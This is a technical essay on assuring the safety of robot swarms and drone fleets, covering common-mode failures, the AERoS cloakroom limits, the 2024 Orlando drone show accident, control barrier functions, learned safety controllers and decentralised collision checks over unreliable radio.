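The k-out-of-N formula also assumes that robots fail independently. That assumption is false for robots that run the same software, use the same map or find their position from the same satellites. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini nevertheless claimed that a swarm has no "common-mode failure point", and Winfield and colleagues repeated the claim in 2025.

A small risk that all the machines fail together can be far greater than the risk that too many fail independently. Suppose a mission has ten drones, each with a 90% chance of finishing, and needs only four to finish. If they fail independently, the mission fails about nine times in a million. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance that a bad software update grounds all ten, the mission fails about once in 100 attempts, roughly 1,100 times as often. Adding more drones with the same update would make almost no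 difference.

Winfield, Harper and Nembrini distinguish random hardware faults from design errors, and they want engineers to look for design errors in both the individual robot and the specification of the swarm. However, they base their list of six faults on the premise that the swarm has no system-wide components, so the list doesn't include a design error shared by every robot.

A team can fill this gap by listing everything that two or more machines share, such as a software version, a map, a satellite signal, a charger or a radio channel. For each item, the team asks what the group would do if that item were faulty for every machine at once. In a fleet, the list also includes the central coordinator and any setting that an operator enters once for all the machines.

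### Limits for a robot cloakroom

AERoS adapts existing guidance on assuring machine-learning systems. The first two of its six stages set limits for the swarm based on its hazards. The worked example is a cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. Robots carry jackets in small boxes through a public space, and each gets information about its neighbours through short-range Bluetooth messages.

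In the first stage, the team describes four things:

- the hazards, such as robots blocking a critical route, and the safety requirements that follow from them
- the place where the robots will work
- the robots, including their sensors, the information they get from neighbours, their number and their top speed
- the collective behaviour that the team wants

The team derives safety requirements for the swarm from these descriptions before choosing how to produce the collective behaviour. In the second stage, it turns the requirements into measurable limits for the specific robots and site. Abeywickrama and colleagues group these limits under performance (mainly collisions), adaptability (mainly stalled robots), human safety and environment.

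A large group will often have some faulty members, so limits that apply only when everything works would be of little use. For the first three groups, AERoS therefore asks for separate limits for faultless, degraded and worst-case operation. The main ones for the cloakroom are these:

| | Faultless | Degraded | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions above 0.5 m/s | Fewer than 1 a day | Less than 0.1% more | Fewer than 2 a day |
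| Robots stationary outside the delivery site | Less than 10% at any time | Less than 10% more | Less than 20% at any time |
| Approaches within 2 metres of a person, all robots together | Fewer than 10 in 1,000 seconds | Less than 10% more | Fewer than 20 in 1,000 seconds |

"Degraded" means that either 10% of the robots have lost all communication or half the wheel motors have failed in 50% of the robots. A robot counts as stationary once it has not moved for more than ten seconds. The 20% limit has no stated condition in the paper, but it comes last in the list, which suggests that it is the worst case.

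Other limits apply to each robot. It has to stay below 0.25 m/s within three metres of a guest, and below 0.5 m/s within two metres of a trained worker. It has to weigh less than 3 kilograms and carry less than 2 kilograms. A robot and load totalling 5 kilograms have about 0.6 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 m/s, so tripping people and blocking their way out are probably greater dangers in the cloakroom than hitting them.

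The limit on stalled robots doesn't fully control that second danger, a blocked route. In a swarm of 50, four stationary robots are within the 10% limit, even if all four are in front of a fire exit. A separate rule requires every robot outside the delivery site to move at least once in 100 seconds, but a robot could obey it by moving back and forth in the doorway. The team also needs a limit for the route itself, such as the width that has to stay clear and how long robots may narrow it.

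The limit on collisions with faulty robots allows 0.1% more than a baseline of fewer than one a day. That baseline means zero collisions in a day, so adding 0.1% still allows none. If testers compared long-run collision rates instead, they would need to record millions of collisions to tell a 0.1% rise from chance. A testable version might require that the swarm have no high-speed collisions for a stated number of days with the radios off in 10% of the robots.

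### What a collective limit asks of each robot

The limit on close approaches applies to the whole swarm, so each robot's share depends on how many robots there are. Suppose the limit is ten approaches in 1,000 seconds. That allows one approach per robot in a swarm of ten, but only 0.2 per robot in a swarm of 50, or one every 83 minutes. A team that expands its swarm from ten robots to 50 therefore has to cut each robot's rate of close approaches to a fifth to stay within the limit.

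If the team had instead allowed each robot one approach in 1,000 seconds, 50 robots could make 50 approaches in that time. Every robot would pass its own test even if people in the room met robots at close range five times as often as before. A collective limit prevents this because it applies to the total number of approaches people experience.

The number of guests also matters, but the cloakroom limit doesn't depend on it. If handing over a jacket brings a robot within two metres of its owner, nine approaches in 1,000 seconds allow about 32 handovers an hour. Fifty guests could collect their jackets in about an hour and a half, but 10,000 guests would need nearly 13 days. For a large event, the team would have to exempt slow approaches at a counter or set the limit per guest, and justify the new figure.

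### What the cloakroom team validated

An expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues validated all but one of them in Gazebo, a 3D robot simulator, using a replica of a 4-by-4-metre laboratory. The exception was a rule that the swarm may operate only where people carry devices that send their location to the robots. The paper does not report the number of simulation runs or any measured rates of collisions, stalls or approaches.

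The room's small size is a serious limitation. A person standing in the middle is within two metres of 79% of the floor and within three metres of all of it. Robots there can hardly avoid close approaches, and the 0.25 m/s speed limit for guests would apply everywhere. The simulation therefore can't show that the limits suit a hall with hundreds of people.

The researchers also chose thresholds that were realistic for their robots, but a limit the robots can meet doesn't necessarily protect people. To show that it does, the team would need separate evidence, for example on how easily guests trip over a robot moving at 0.25 m/s. Abeywickrama and colleagues present the figures as examples, and anyone running a real cloakroom should treat them that way. The later stages of AERoS, which cover testing and deployment, can't make up for a wrong limit.

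### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements flew a holiday show with 500 drones at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The accident is a good test of whether limits for the whole group would have caught the mistakes people make while setting up a show. It can't test methods for emergent behaviour, because a light show is a centrally controlled fleet.

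The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its final report on 15 September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local news account of the findings, someone had entered a centre for the show about 5 metres from the intended place, which caused the software to assign drones to the wrong flight paths. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, enough to move a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

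The drones also had data problems. About five rejected the launch data shortly before the show. The crew rebooted the system, which fixed most of them, and removed two drones. When the crew adjusted the show's centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500.

The last error concerned the geofence, a virtual boundary meant to contain a stray drone. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced the fence's buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value. The wider buffer reduced the safety area, presumably because it set the fence further out from the planned show and so nearer to the crowd.

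The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, from January 2025, also mentioned that the file with the final flight paths had not been sent to the drones. According to WDBO, the final report gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the place where the drones stood.

FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone that hit the boy climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly and then descended, reaching up to 66 miles per hour (30 m/s). Its last recorded speed was about 45 miles per hour (20 m/s). At that speed, the drone, which weighed about one kilogram, had roughly 200 joules of kinetic energy, four times as much as at 10 m/s.

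Measurable limits could have caught each of these errors before take-off:

| Error | Limit that it would have broken | Check before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Show centre 5 metres off | Each drone stands within a stated distance of the start of its path | Compare the drones' measured positions with the loaded file |
| Heading 7 degrees off | No flight path comes closer to spectators than the approved distance | Calculate the shortest distance from the loaded paths to the crowd line |
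| Update or launch data missing on some drones | Every drone that takes off has the same, current show data | Have each drone report its file version, and remove any that differs |
| Geofence buffer at 5 metres | Every drone uses the company's current setting | Read the value back from the drones |

The limit on starting positions would probably have helped most, because the misplaced centre put drones on crossing paths. Correcting the geofence alone might have made little difference, since a drone at 30 m/s covers the extra 4 metres in about 0.13 seconds.

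Copying the cloakroom limits would not have prevented the accident. A limit on collisions per day reveals a failure only after drones have collided, so for a light show each such limit must be paired with a condition that someone can check on the ground. The cloakroom's tolerance for faults would also be too generous. Two faulty drones out of 500 are only 0.4%, but a drone that flies with the wrong position can hit its neighbours, while one that stays on the ground leaves a gap in the picture. As with the e-pucks, a partly working machine is more dangerous than one that has stopped, so a light show should not accept any partly working drones.

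The answer to Hunt and Hauert's fourth question, whether users can step in, is also uncomfortable in this case. FOX 35 reports that the pilot lost control of 43 drones. He told investigators that intervening could have created additional hazards, and he let the show go on. The remaining drones finished without further incident. But if the team had asked the question beforehand, it would have known that it had no good way to stop the show in mid-air. The answer to the third question was better, because every drone carried a memory card with its flight data, and investigators had more than 40 cards to analyse.

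The 1-metre buffer was already company policy on the night of the show, so setting the right limit was not enough. WDBO reports that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings. The pilot had flown about 300 shows, and he told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through his checklist might have prevented the accident. The FAA suspended a pilot's licence over safety violations at the show. Sky Elements accepts the NTSB's findings and says it now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent verification, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. Software that keeps the drones from arming until every value matches would be an even stronger safeguard, because a pilot running late could not skip it.

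## Designing control that keeps the robots apart

The Sky Elements drones followed fixed paths, so a check before take-off could have caught the errors. Robots that choose their movements as they go need control software that keeps them apart at every moment. Engineers can design such software and prove that it works, but the proof depends on assumptions about how hard the robots can brake, what information they have about one another and whether their neighbours cooperate.

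### The control barrier function

A control barrier function is a function of the system's state that stays non-negative while the system is safe, and engineers use it to limit which commands the software may issue. For a wheeled robot that has to stay a metre from a wall, the function h could be the distance to the wall minus one metre. It is positive when the robot is further away and zero at the limit. The software may issue only commands that satisfy

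dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

where κ is a function that is zero when h is zero and rises with h. In words, h may fall quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. A system that starts safe and always obeys the condition therefore stays safe. For h to count as a control barrier function, the machine must have at least one command within its physical limits that satisfies the condition, whatever state it is in.

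Suppose κ(h) is h per second. A robot 3 m outside the limit may then approach at up to 3 m/s, and a robot 0.5 m outside it may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. The robot slows as it gets closer and never crosses the limit. This function works only if the robot can change speed almost instantly, so a robot that takes several metres to stop needs a function that also depends on its speed.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, derived one for pairs of robots with limited braking:

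h = √(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(d − Dₛ)) − w

Here d is the distance between robots i and j, Dₛ is the minimum separation, αᵢ and αⱼ are the robots' maximum accelerations, and w is their closing speed. The square root is the highest closing speed at which they can still brake in the space left, so h is the margin between that limit and their current closing speed. The paper uses γh³ for κ(h), where a larger γ lets the robots brake later.

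### How much room two robots need

Setting h to zero gives the smallest safe gap beyond the minimum separation:

d − Dₛ = w²/(2(αᵢ + αⱼ))

If two robots drive straight at each other at 5 m/s each, they close at 10 m/s. When each brakes at 4 m/s², that speed falls by 8 m/s every second, so they need 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres to stop. If half a second passes before either brakes, the gap shrinks by another 5 metres. The formula doesn't include this delay, so the designer has to add the extra distance.

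| What happens | Gap needed beyond the minimum separation |
|---|---|
| Both brake at once | 6.25 m |
| Both brake after half a second | 11.25 m |
| Both brake at once, but a wet floor halves their braking | 12.5 m |
| Only one reacts, at once, and the other keeps coming | 12.5 m |
| Only one reacts, after half a second | 17.5 m |

In the last two rows, the robot that reacts has to stop and then reverse until it is moving away as fast as the other approaches. Speed matters even more than delay, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 10 m/s each, the robots in the first row would need 25 metres.

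### The smallest change to a planned command

A safety filter applies the barrier condition to commands from a planner that may know nothing about collisions. In the version by Wang and colleagues, it repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The planner proposes an acceleration û for the robot.
2. The filter takes the relative position and velocity of each nearby robot and calculates h for each pair.
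3. It turns each barrier condition into a limit on the robot's acceleration. The limits have the form Au ≤ b, where u is the command and A and b depend on the measurements.
4. If û is within all the limits, the robot carries it out unchanged.
5. If not, the filter finds the command u that makes ‖u − û‖² as small as possible while satisfying every limit and the robot's own maximum acceleration.

The last step is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. For the head-on pair, the limit applies to the sum of the two accelerations towards each other:

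aᵢ + aⱼ ≤ γh³ − (αᵢ + αⱼ)w/√(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(d − Dₛ))

Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that both planners propose to carry on at 5 m/s, which means zero acceleration. The filter's response depends on the gap at that moment:

| Gap beyond the minimum separation | h | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 12.25 m | 4 m/s | None |
| 9 m | 2 m/s | Each robot brakes at 1.33 m/s² |
| 6.25 m | 0 | Each robot brakes at its full 4 m/s² |

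The limit restricts only acceleration along the line between the robots. Robots slightly off a head-on course are still free to move sideways, so they can often pass each other without stopping.

### Sharing the duty so that each robot can act alone

At the 9-metre gap, the two robots have to brake at a combined 2.67 m/s². In a fleet, a central computer can solve the problem for all the robots at once and send each one its command. A swarm has no such computer, and a robot can't delay braking until it has data on how hard its neighbour will brake.

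Wang and colleagues therefore divide the limit between the two robots in fixed proportion to their braking ability. Robot i takes the fraction αᵢ/(αᵢ + αⱼ) and robot j takes the rest. If each robot meets its share, the pair meets the original limit, and neither needs to know the other's command.

Proportional shares matter when the robots' braking limits differ. Suppose one can brake at 6 m/s² and the other, heavily loaded, at only 2 m/s². At the 6.25-metre gap the pair needs 8 m/s² in total, and the shares are exactly 6 and 2 m/s². An equal split would require 4 m/s² from the loaded robot, more than it can deliver.

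To calculate its share of the duty to avoid a collision, a robot has to know its neighbour's braking limit. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) compares three ways of dividing this duty. In one of them, the robot estimates the limit from the neighbour's movements, so the neighbour doesn't have to supply it. This is useful in a mixed group without reliable radio, though a robot can learn little about the limit of a neighbour that has never braked hard.

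A robot can also ignore distant neighbours. With the speeds, braking and γ used above, the 2017 paper's formula gives a radius equal to the minimum separation plus about 10.9 metres. If two robots are further apart than this, no manoeuvre by either can break the condition. The robot's sensors have to reach at least that far, and further if there is a delay.

Because of this radius, the computation for each robot hardly depends on the size of the group. On a laptop, the central version took 11.8 milliseconds per update for 20 robots and 238.3 for 100, while the decentralised version took 6 milliseconds for 20 and 8 for 100. The decentralised version is more cautious, because robots that can't coordinate have to start avoiding one another earlier. When 20 simulated robots swapped places across a circle, they moved much more slowly near one another without central control.

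The researchers also tried the decentralised filter on eight small wheeled robots whose planners they had designed to cause collisions. The robots swapped places in a confined space without colliding. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that lets outside researchers run their own programs on its robots over the internet. A filter that updates more than 30 times a second stops those programs from crashing the robots into one another. An AI planner poses much the same problem as the visitors' code, because the operator can't check in advance everything it might do. Wang, Egerstedt and Ames (2017) extended the method to teams of quadrotors.

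### Two alternatives to the barrier filter

Reciprocal velocity avoidance is older and simpler. Each robot works out which velocities would make it collide with a neighbour in the next few seconds if the neighbour kept its present velocity. It then picks the velocity outside that set that is closest to the one it would otherwise use. "Reciprocal" means that each robot makes half of the necessary change and relies on its neighbour to make the rest.

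The basic method assumes that robots can change velocity instantly. For this reason, Wang and colleagues consider it unsuitable for fast manoeuvres, although it needs little computation. A robot that can accelerate at 4 m/s² needs one second to reach a sideways speed of 4 m/s, and the head-on pair could close by 10 metres in that time. The objection is weaker against later variants, which add acceleration limits. Two warehouse robots that move at 0.5 m/s and brake at 1 m/s² need only 25 centimetres in total to stop, and a slightly larger separation covers that distance.

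Run-time assurance lets a complex controller run until a monitor detects that it is close to becoming unsafe. The monitor then hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from the Technology Innovation Institute, traces the term to a 1999 paper and describes the method's long use in aerospace. Feng and colleagues recommend run-time assurance, together with hardware safeguards, for robots controlled by large AI models.

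The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent a collision. If the simple controller only brakes, the head-on pair needs 6.25 metres for braking and 5 metres for the half-second delay. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the gap can shrink by another metre between checks, so the monitor has to switch controllers when the gap is 12.25 metres. It would interrupt the complex controller even if that controller was about to turn away safely at 10 metres.

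| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal velocity avoidance | Neighbours use the same rule, and velocity changes are almost instant | Very little computing, but a larger separation to cover braking | Slow robots that stop within a short distance |
| Barrier filter | Known braking limits, accurate relative positions and speeds, and neighbours that do their share | A small optimisation at every update, and a barrier function that someone has to derive | Fast or crowded robots with well-understood motion |
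| Run-time assurance | A simple controller that is safe from the moment of the switch | A second controller, a monitor and some needless interruptions | Planners too complex to analyse, and hazards other than collision |

TII warns that monitoring a fleet gets exponentially harder as the fleet grows. This is too pessimistic for collisions alone, because each robot only needs to watch the others within a fixed radius. The warning is more plausible for shared resources such as landing space, where whether an action is safe for one drone depends on what all the others do.

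The methods also work together. A team could put a barrier filter behind an AI planner and a braking controller behind the filter, in case the filter finds no safe command.

### Learned controllers for large groups

Deriving a barrier function by hand is hard for drones with complicated dynamics and limited motors, so researchers have trained neural networks to find one. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024), an influential example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, represents the group as a graph. Each robot is a point, with links to the robots and obstacles within its sensing range. One network calculates h for a robot from its links, and a second outputs the robot's command.

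The graph makes it possible to train on a small group and deploy in a large one. Each robot uses the same function and looks only at its own surroundings, so the function doesn't depend on the total number of robots. A neighbour's influence fades to zero at the edge of the sensing range, which keeps h from jumping when a robot comes into view. The paper proves that if the function satisfies the barrier condition in every arrangement of robots, it keeps a group of any size safe.

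Training takes about three hours. The software simulates eight robots and labels a state safe if the robots then avoid collision for a set number of steps, usually 32. It adjusts the first network wherever the barrier condition fails and trains the second network to imitate a central safety filter. After training, the robots need no central computer.

Two newer methods from the same research group learn the task and the safety limits together. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025), or DGPPO, doesn't need a ready-made planner for a filter to correct. It also accounts for real controllers issuing commands at intervals. In continuous time, the barrier condition is a linear limit on the command for most robot models, but in discrete time it may be nonlinear, which makes a valid barrier function harder to find. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal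 Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) trains for zero violations and reports safe collaborative flights with Crazyflies, which are palm-sized research drones. This training doesn't guarantee zero violations. In simulation, the method's safety rate was similar to that of the most cautious method it was compared with.

Choi, So and colleagues (2026) report the most demanding recent hardware tests in *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*. They used DGPPO to train drones that carry a shared load on cables. The table compares their simulated results with those of the 2024 work.

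| Work | Trained on | Tested in simulation on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, simple dynamics | 8 robots | 1,024 robots and 128 obstacles | Over 98% reached the goal without a collision |
| Zhang and colleagues, nonlinear dynamics | 8 robots | Up to 1,024 robots | Over 55% reached the goal without a collision |
| Choi and colleagues, normal conditions | 3 to 5 drones | 5 drones | 76.2% kept within every safety limit |
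| The same, with 5% of messages lost | 3 to 5 drones | 5 drones | 61.4% |
| The same, with 4.5 cm of added sensor noise | 3 to 5 drones | 5 drones | 52.6% |

The percentages count individual robots, so 98% of 1,024 could still mean that about 20 robots collided or failed to arrive. The two papers' measures also differ. The payload drones had to avoid collisions, stay near their assigned corners of the load and keep it clear of obstacles, so some of their violations were not collisions.

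On real Crazyflies, teams of three completed all ten test courses. Teams of four, five and six flew two courses each, and the only failure was a six-drone team that stopped half a metre short of its goal. Groups of five and three drones also carried separate loads past each other without colliding. This is encouraging because teams of six were outside the training range and the network wasn't retrained for the real drones. But the flights were few and all indoors. A central computer estimated the drones' positions and supplied each one with its local view, so the tests didn't cover onboard sensing. The results are also counts of completed tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the 76.2%.

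The proof applies to a learned barrier function only if the function satisfies the barrier condition everywhere. Training checks a large sample of states, so it may miss a dangerous state that lies between them. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how often a system satisfies its barrier conditions, which is a sensible way to compare controllers but no substitute for a guarantee. A system that checks the condition 30 times a second and satisfies it 99.9% of the time violates it about once every 33 seconds.

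### Building rules and physics into the network

The Penn researchers hope to narrow this gap by giving networks some knowledge in advance. According to Pappas, Rahul Mangharam's team favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with human-written rules. He wants to build physical limits, safety boundaries and operating principles into the system, and calls the result physics-informed neural networks.

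In the usual form of such a network, developers add a penalty to the training score:

total error = error on the data + λ × violation of the known equations

The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes predictions that violate the physics. For example, if a network predicts a drone's path, training would penalize a turn sharper than the motors allow. The network then needs less data and makes fewer implausible predictions, which also helps a safety filter that relies on its output.

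The penalty discourages violations without ruling them out, and training applies it only at sampled points. Motion that obeys the laws of physics can also still end in a collision. Engineers can guarantee some rules by design. For example, if the last step of the network caps every command at the motor's maximum, no input can produce a larger one. A separation rule is harder to build in this way because it depends on other robots. To prove that the robots stay apart, engineers have to verify the barrier condition over the whole range of states, or put a filter after the network and verify the filter.

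### When no command satisfies every limit

A robot with one neighbour can usually satisfy its limit, but in a crowd it may have to brake for a neighbour in front, speed up for one behind and keep clear of a wall at the same time. If no command satisfies all these limits, the quadratic program has no solution.

Wang and colleagues respond with a stricter barrier function, which ensures that each pair of robots can brake to a standstill without coming too close. They also add a switch, a form of run-time assurance with braking as the simple controller. When the filter finds no allowed command, the robot brakes as hard as it can and waits until one exists.

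The stricter function's extra safety requires more space between robots. When two robots travel one behind the other at 5 m/s, the gap between them isn't closing, so the original function lets them travel at the minimum separation. The stricter one requires a further 3.1 metres, because it keeps each robot's whole stopping path clear of the other's. In a simulation with two robots, the filter intervened for 5.4 seconds with the stricter function and 4.5 seconds with the original. The method also requires a machine that can safely stand still. A quadrotor can do this for a while by hovering, but a fixed-wing drone can't.

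### Deadlock

Two robots that meet in a narrow passage may both stop and stay there. Wang and colleagues call this deadlock and define it as a state in which a robot is stationary and its filtered command is zero, although its planner commands it to move. The separation guarantee still holds, but deadlocked robots can block a fire exit or drain their batteries.

Their remedy resembles a traffic rule. Each deadlocked robot shifts its planned command to the left, or loosens the limit on its left and tightens the one on its right. The robots then circle clockwise round one another and separate. A shared rule is better than random movements, which might leave two robots repeatedly blocking each other. The remedy doesn't work if a robot has no room to move. Robots may also keep moving without ever reaching their goals, a problem known as livelock, because the filter doesn't take those goals into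 account.

Learned controllers have the same difficulty. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a smaller share of robots reached their goals as the area became more crowded, probably because of deadlocks. Another method, which rewarded robots for reaching their goals, got nearly all of them there but had more collisions. Because a group of robots that never moves has a perfect safety rate, a high safety rate should always be reported with the share of robots that reached their goals.

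### Neighbours that do not cooperate

Sharing the duty to avoid a collision fails if one robot doesn't do its share. That robot may be broken, belong to another company or run an older version of the software. If the gap between the head-on pair is 6.25 metres more than the minimum separation and only one robot brakes, they are still closing at about 7 m/s when they reach the minimum.

Learned controllers still depend on how the other robots behave. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) states that guaranteeing one robot's safety requires the cooperation of its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues likewise rely on every robot following the policy used in training, so their guarantee doesn't cover a swarm with even one drone that follows a different policy.

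For obstacles that don't try to avoid the robot, Wang and colleagues give a version of the barrier function that counts only the robot's own braking. This version produces the 12.5 metres in the table of stopping distances. It assumes that the obstacle keeps a constant velocity, so it suits a passing cart better than a child who suddenly runs. Treating every neighbour this way would be safer, but it would require twice the braking distance and slow a crowded group. A reasonable compromise is to treat a machine as cooperative only while it identifies itself as a member of the group and behaves like one.

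### Wrong positions and weak brakes

The filter uses measured positions and speeds. If each robot's position can be wrong by half a metre, the true gap may be a metre smaller than the measured one, so the designer has to add a metre to the required gap. If each speed may also be 0.5 m/s higher than measured, the pair could be closing at 11 m/s instead of 10 and need 7.6 metres to brake instead of 6.25. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists outdated estimates, communication delay and insufficient braking among the faults that can invalidate the assumptions behind an action.

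Choi and colleagues show how to include one such error in the proof. Their network chooses a point for the drone to fly to, and a simpler controller flies it there with some tracking error. They tighten every safety limit by the largest possible tracking error, multiplied by the most the limit can change per unit of error. If the network satisfies the tightened limits at each step, the drone satisfies the original ones at every moment in between.

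This theorem has not been shown to apply to the drones that were flown. It needs a bound on the worst tracking error, but the paper reports mean errors, which were below 5.8 centimetres. It also assumes that the network always satisfies the tightened limits, but in simulation the network often broke even the ordinary ones. The flights are therefore practical evidence that the controller works, and the theorem shows what a better controller would have to achieve.

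A margin fixed at design time has to cover the worst error expected in the operating conditions, which can make it very wide. The alternative is to use reachable sets to recalculate where each machine could be during operation.

### When avoiding a collision creates another hazard

A filter protects only against the hazards written into it. A drone that swerves away from another drone may fly over spectators, and a robot with a tall load may tip over when it brakes hard. The "smallest change" is also smallest only by the measure the filter uses. If that measure is the difference between accelerations, a swerve towards the crowd counts as the same size as an equal swerve away from it.

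Engineers can add limits for other hazards, as *The Robotarium* does for the edges of its workspace, and can penalize changes in a dangerous direction more heavily. But each new limit makes it more likely that no command satisfies them all. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which limits to relax first, for example by letting a drone damage itself rather than fly over people.

The simple controller in run-time assurance needs the same scrutiny. In July 2023, according to TII, a fault during a 500-drone light show in Melbourne led as many as 440 drones to attempt emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost. Nobody was hurt, and landing in the water may have been better than landing on the crowd. But a landing routine that is safe over a field may not be safe over a river, so the team has to verify the simple controller at the site where the group will fly.

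## Checking for collisions in flight over an unreliable radio

In a laboratory, ceiling cameras can almost instantly supply the positions and speeds that a safety filter needs. Outdoors, drones usually have to send this data to one another by radio, and a message may arrive late or not at all. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested a collision check under these conditions with eight drones. Each drone calculates where it could be over the next four seconds, broadcasts the result and brakes if its possible positions overlap with another drone's.

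### Reachable sets and face-lifting

A reachable set contains every state a machine could reach within a given time, allowing for uncertainty about its present state. If the sets computed for two drones don't overlap, and each includes everything its drone might do, the drones can't collide during that time. Simulations can't establish this, because each run follows only one of the possible paths.

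Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, note that the exact set is often extremely difficult or even impossible to compute. Engineers therefore compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. The excess can cause a needless stop, but it can't hide a collision. One way to do this is face-lifting, which Dang and Maler (1998), in *Reachability analysis via face lifting*, introduced:

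1. Draw a box around all the states the drone might be in now, allowing for measurement error.
2. For each face of the box, use a model of the drone's motion to find the fastest rate at which any state near that face could move outwards.
3. Push the face outwards at that rate for a short time step.
4. Repeat with the new box until the steps cover the whole look-ahead time.

Smaller steps give a tighter fit but take longer to compute. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) adapted the method for real-time use. The software first takes large steps to get a rough answer quickly, then keeps halving the step and starting again until time runs out. In one example from Phillips and colleagues, the boxes of two drones overlapped after one millisecond of computing, which would have triggered a false alarm. After 50 milliseconds, the boxes had shrunk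 enough to show that the drones were safe.

Suppose a drone flies east at 10 m/s and its measured position may be wrong by up to 1.5 metres. A box covering everywhere it could be over the next four seconds is 43 metres long and 3 metres wide. If the drone's velocity may also be wrong by up to 1 m/s in any direction, the box grows to 47 by 11 metres, four times the area.

Each drone broadcasts a single box that encloses all the smaller ones. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), whose *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* the method builds on, explain that the full list could run to hundreds of boxes, too many to send. But a single box covers more area than necessary if the drone flies diagonally. Counting only the position error, the box for a drone heading north-east covers about 980 square metres, against 129 for the one heading east. The single box also omits timing,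 so two drones that will cross the same spot two seconds apart trigger an alarm.

### One cycle in flight

The eight identical quadcopters each carried a GPS receiver, a Raspberry Pi 4 computer and a low-power radio that formed a mesh network with the others. Their maximum speed was 10 m/s. Every half second, each drone went through these steps:

1. It computed its box for the next four seconds, with about 5 milliseconds allowed for the work.
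2. It broadcast the box together with its start and expiry times.
3. When a neighbour's box arrived, it checked that the box had not expired.
4. It compared that box with its own latest one.
5. If the two overlapped, it braked and hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear.

Braking in a straight line keeps the drone inside the box it has already sent, whereas a swerve might take it outside.

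Like a swarm, the drones detected conflicts without a central controller, but they needed an operator to let them resume. Phillips and colleagues had found a centralised approach too unreliable with such small radios. A fleet with better communications could run the same check on each drone as a backup to the fleet's coordinator.

### The forced rendezvous

For the test, the drones tracked a ground target over an area of 7,800 square metres. The ground station then ordered all of them to the same point at the same height, as a faulty controller might. In all 140 attempts to force a collision, the drones detected the danger, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have collided, and avoided it.

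This is strong evidence that the method can work in real wind and with ordinary GPS errors. It is unclear whether the 140 attempts were separate tests, because the paper's abstract uses that number for individual vehicle flights, including six flights by the whole group. If each drone in a group test counts as an attempt, the 140 attempts aren't independent trials. Even 140 independent successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

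The average warning time also doesn't show the shortest one, which matters more for safety. A drone flying at 10 m/s needs 12.5 metres to stop at the braking rate of 4 m/s² used in earlier examples. It would cover that distance in 1.25 seconds at full speed, so any shorter warning comes too late for the drone to stop.

### Lost and late messages

On average, the drones received only about 60% of the messages they should have. This loss had not appeared in the team's simulations, which modelled an ideal network without the delays and losses of the real one. Tran and colleagues had likewise assumed that every message would eventually arrive when they tested the earlier version on eight simulated quadcopters, where messages took 1 to 2.6 milliseconds on average. Outdoors, they took 300 to 600 milliseconds on average, more than a hundred times as long.

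Phillips and colleagues flew in two phases and measured the slowest case for each drone:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest computation of a box | 15–16 ms | 4.7–5.3 ms |
| Slowest comparison of two boxes | 0.007–0.012 ms | 0.58–0.71 ms |
| Slowest broadcast | 0.58–0.97 s | 1.92–2.77 s |

The box computation overran in the first phase because the software started another round of refinement whenever any time remained, and always finished a round once it had started. For the second phase, the researchers added a formula that predicts how long the next round will take, and the drone skips the round if it won't fit in the time left.

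The radio got worse in the meantime, and the paper doesn't explain why. A box that takes 2.8 seconds to arrive covers only about another 1.2 seconds of the sender's movements, slightly less time than a drone at full speed needs to brake. With the two-second look-ahead that Tran and colleagues used, that box would have expired before it arrived.

The paper also calculates how many drones the onboard computer could handle. In each cycle of length Tᵥ, a drone computes and encodes its own box once, then decodes and compares a box from each of the other N − 1 drones:

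N ≤ (Tᵥ − time to compute and encode)/(time to decode and compare) + 1

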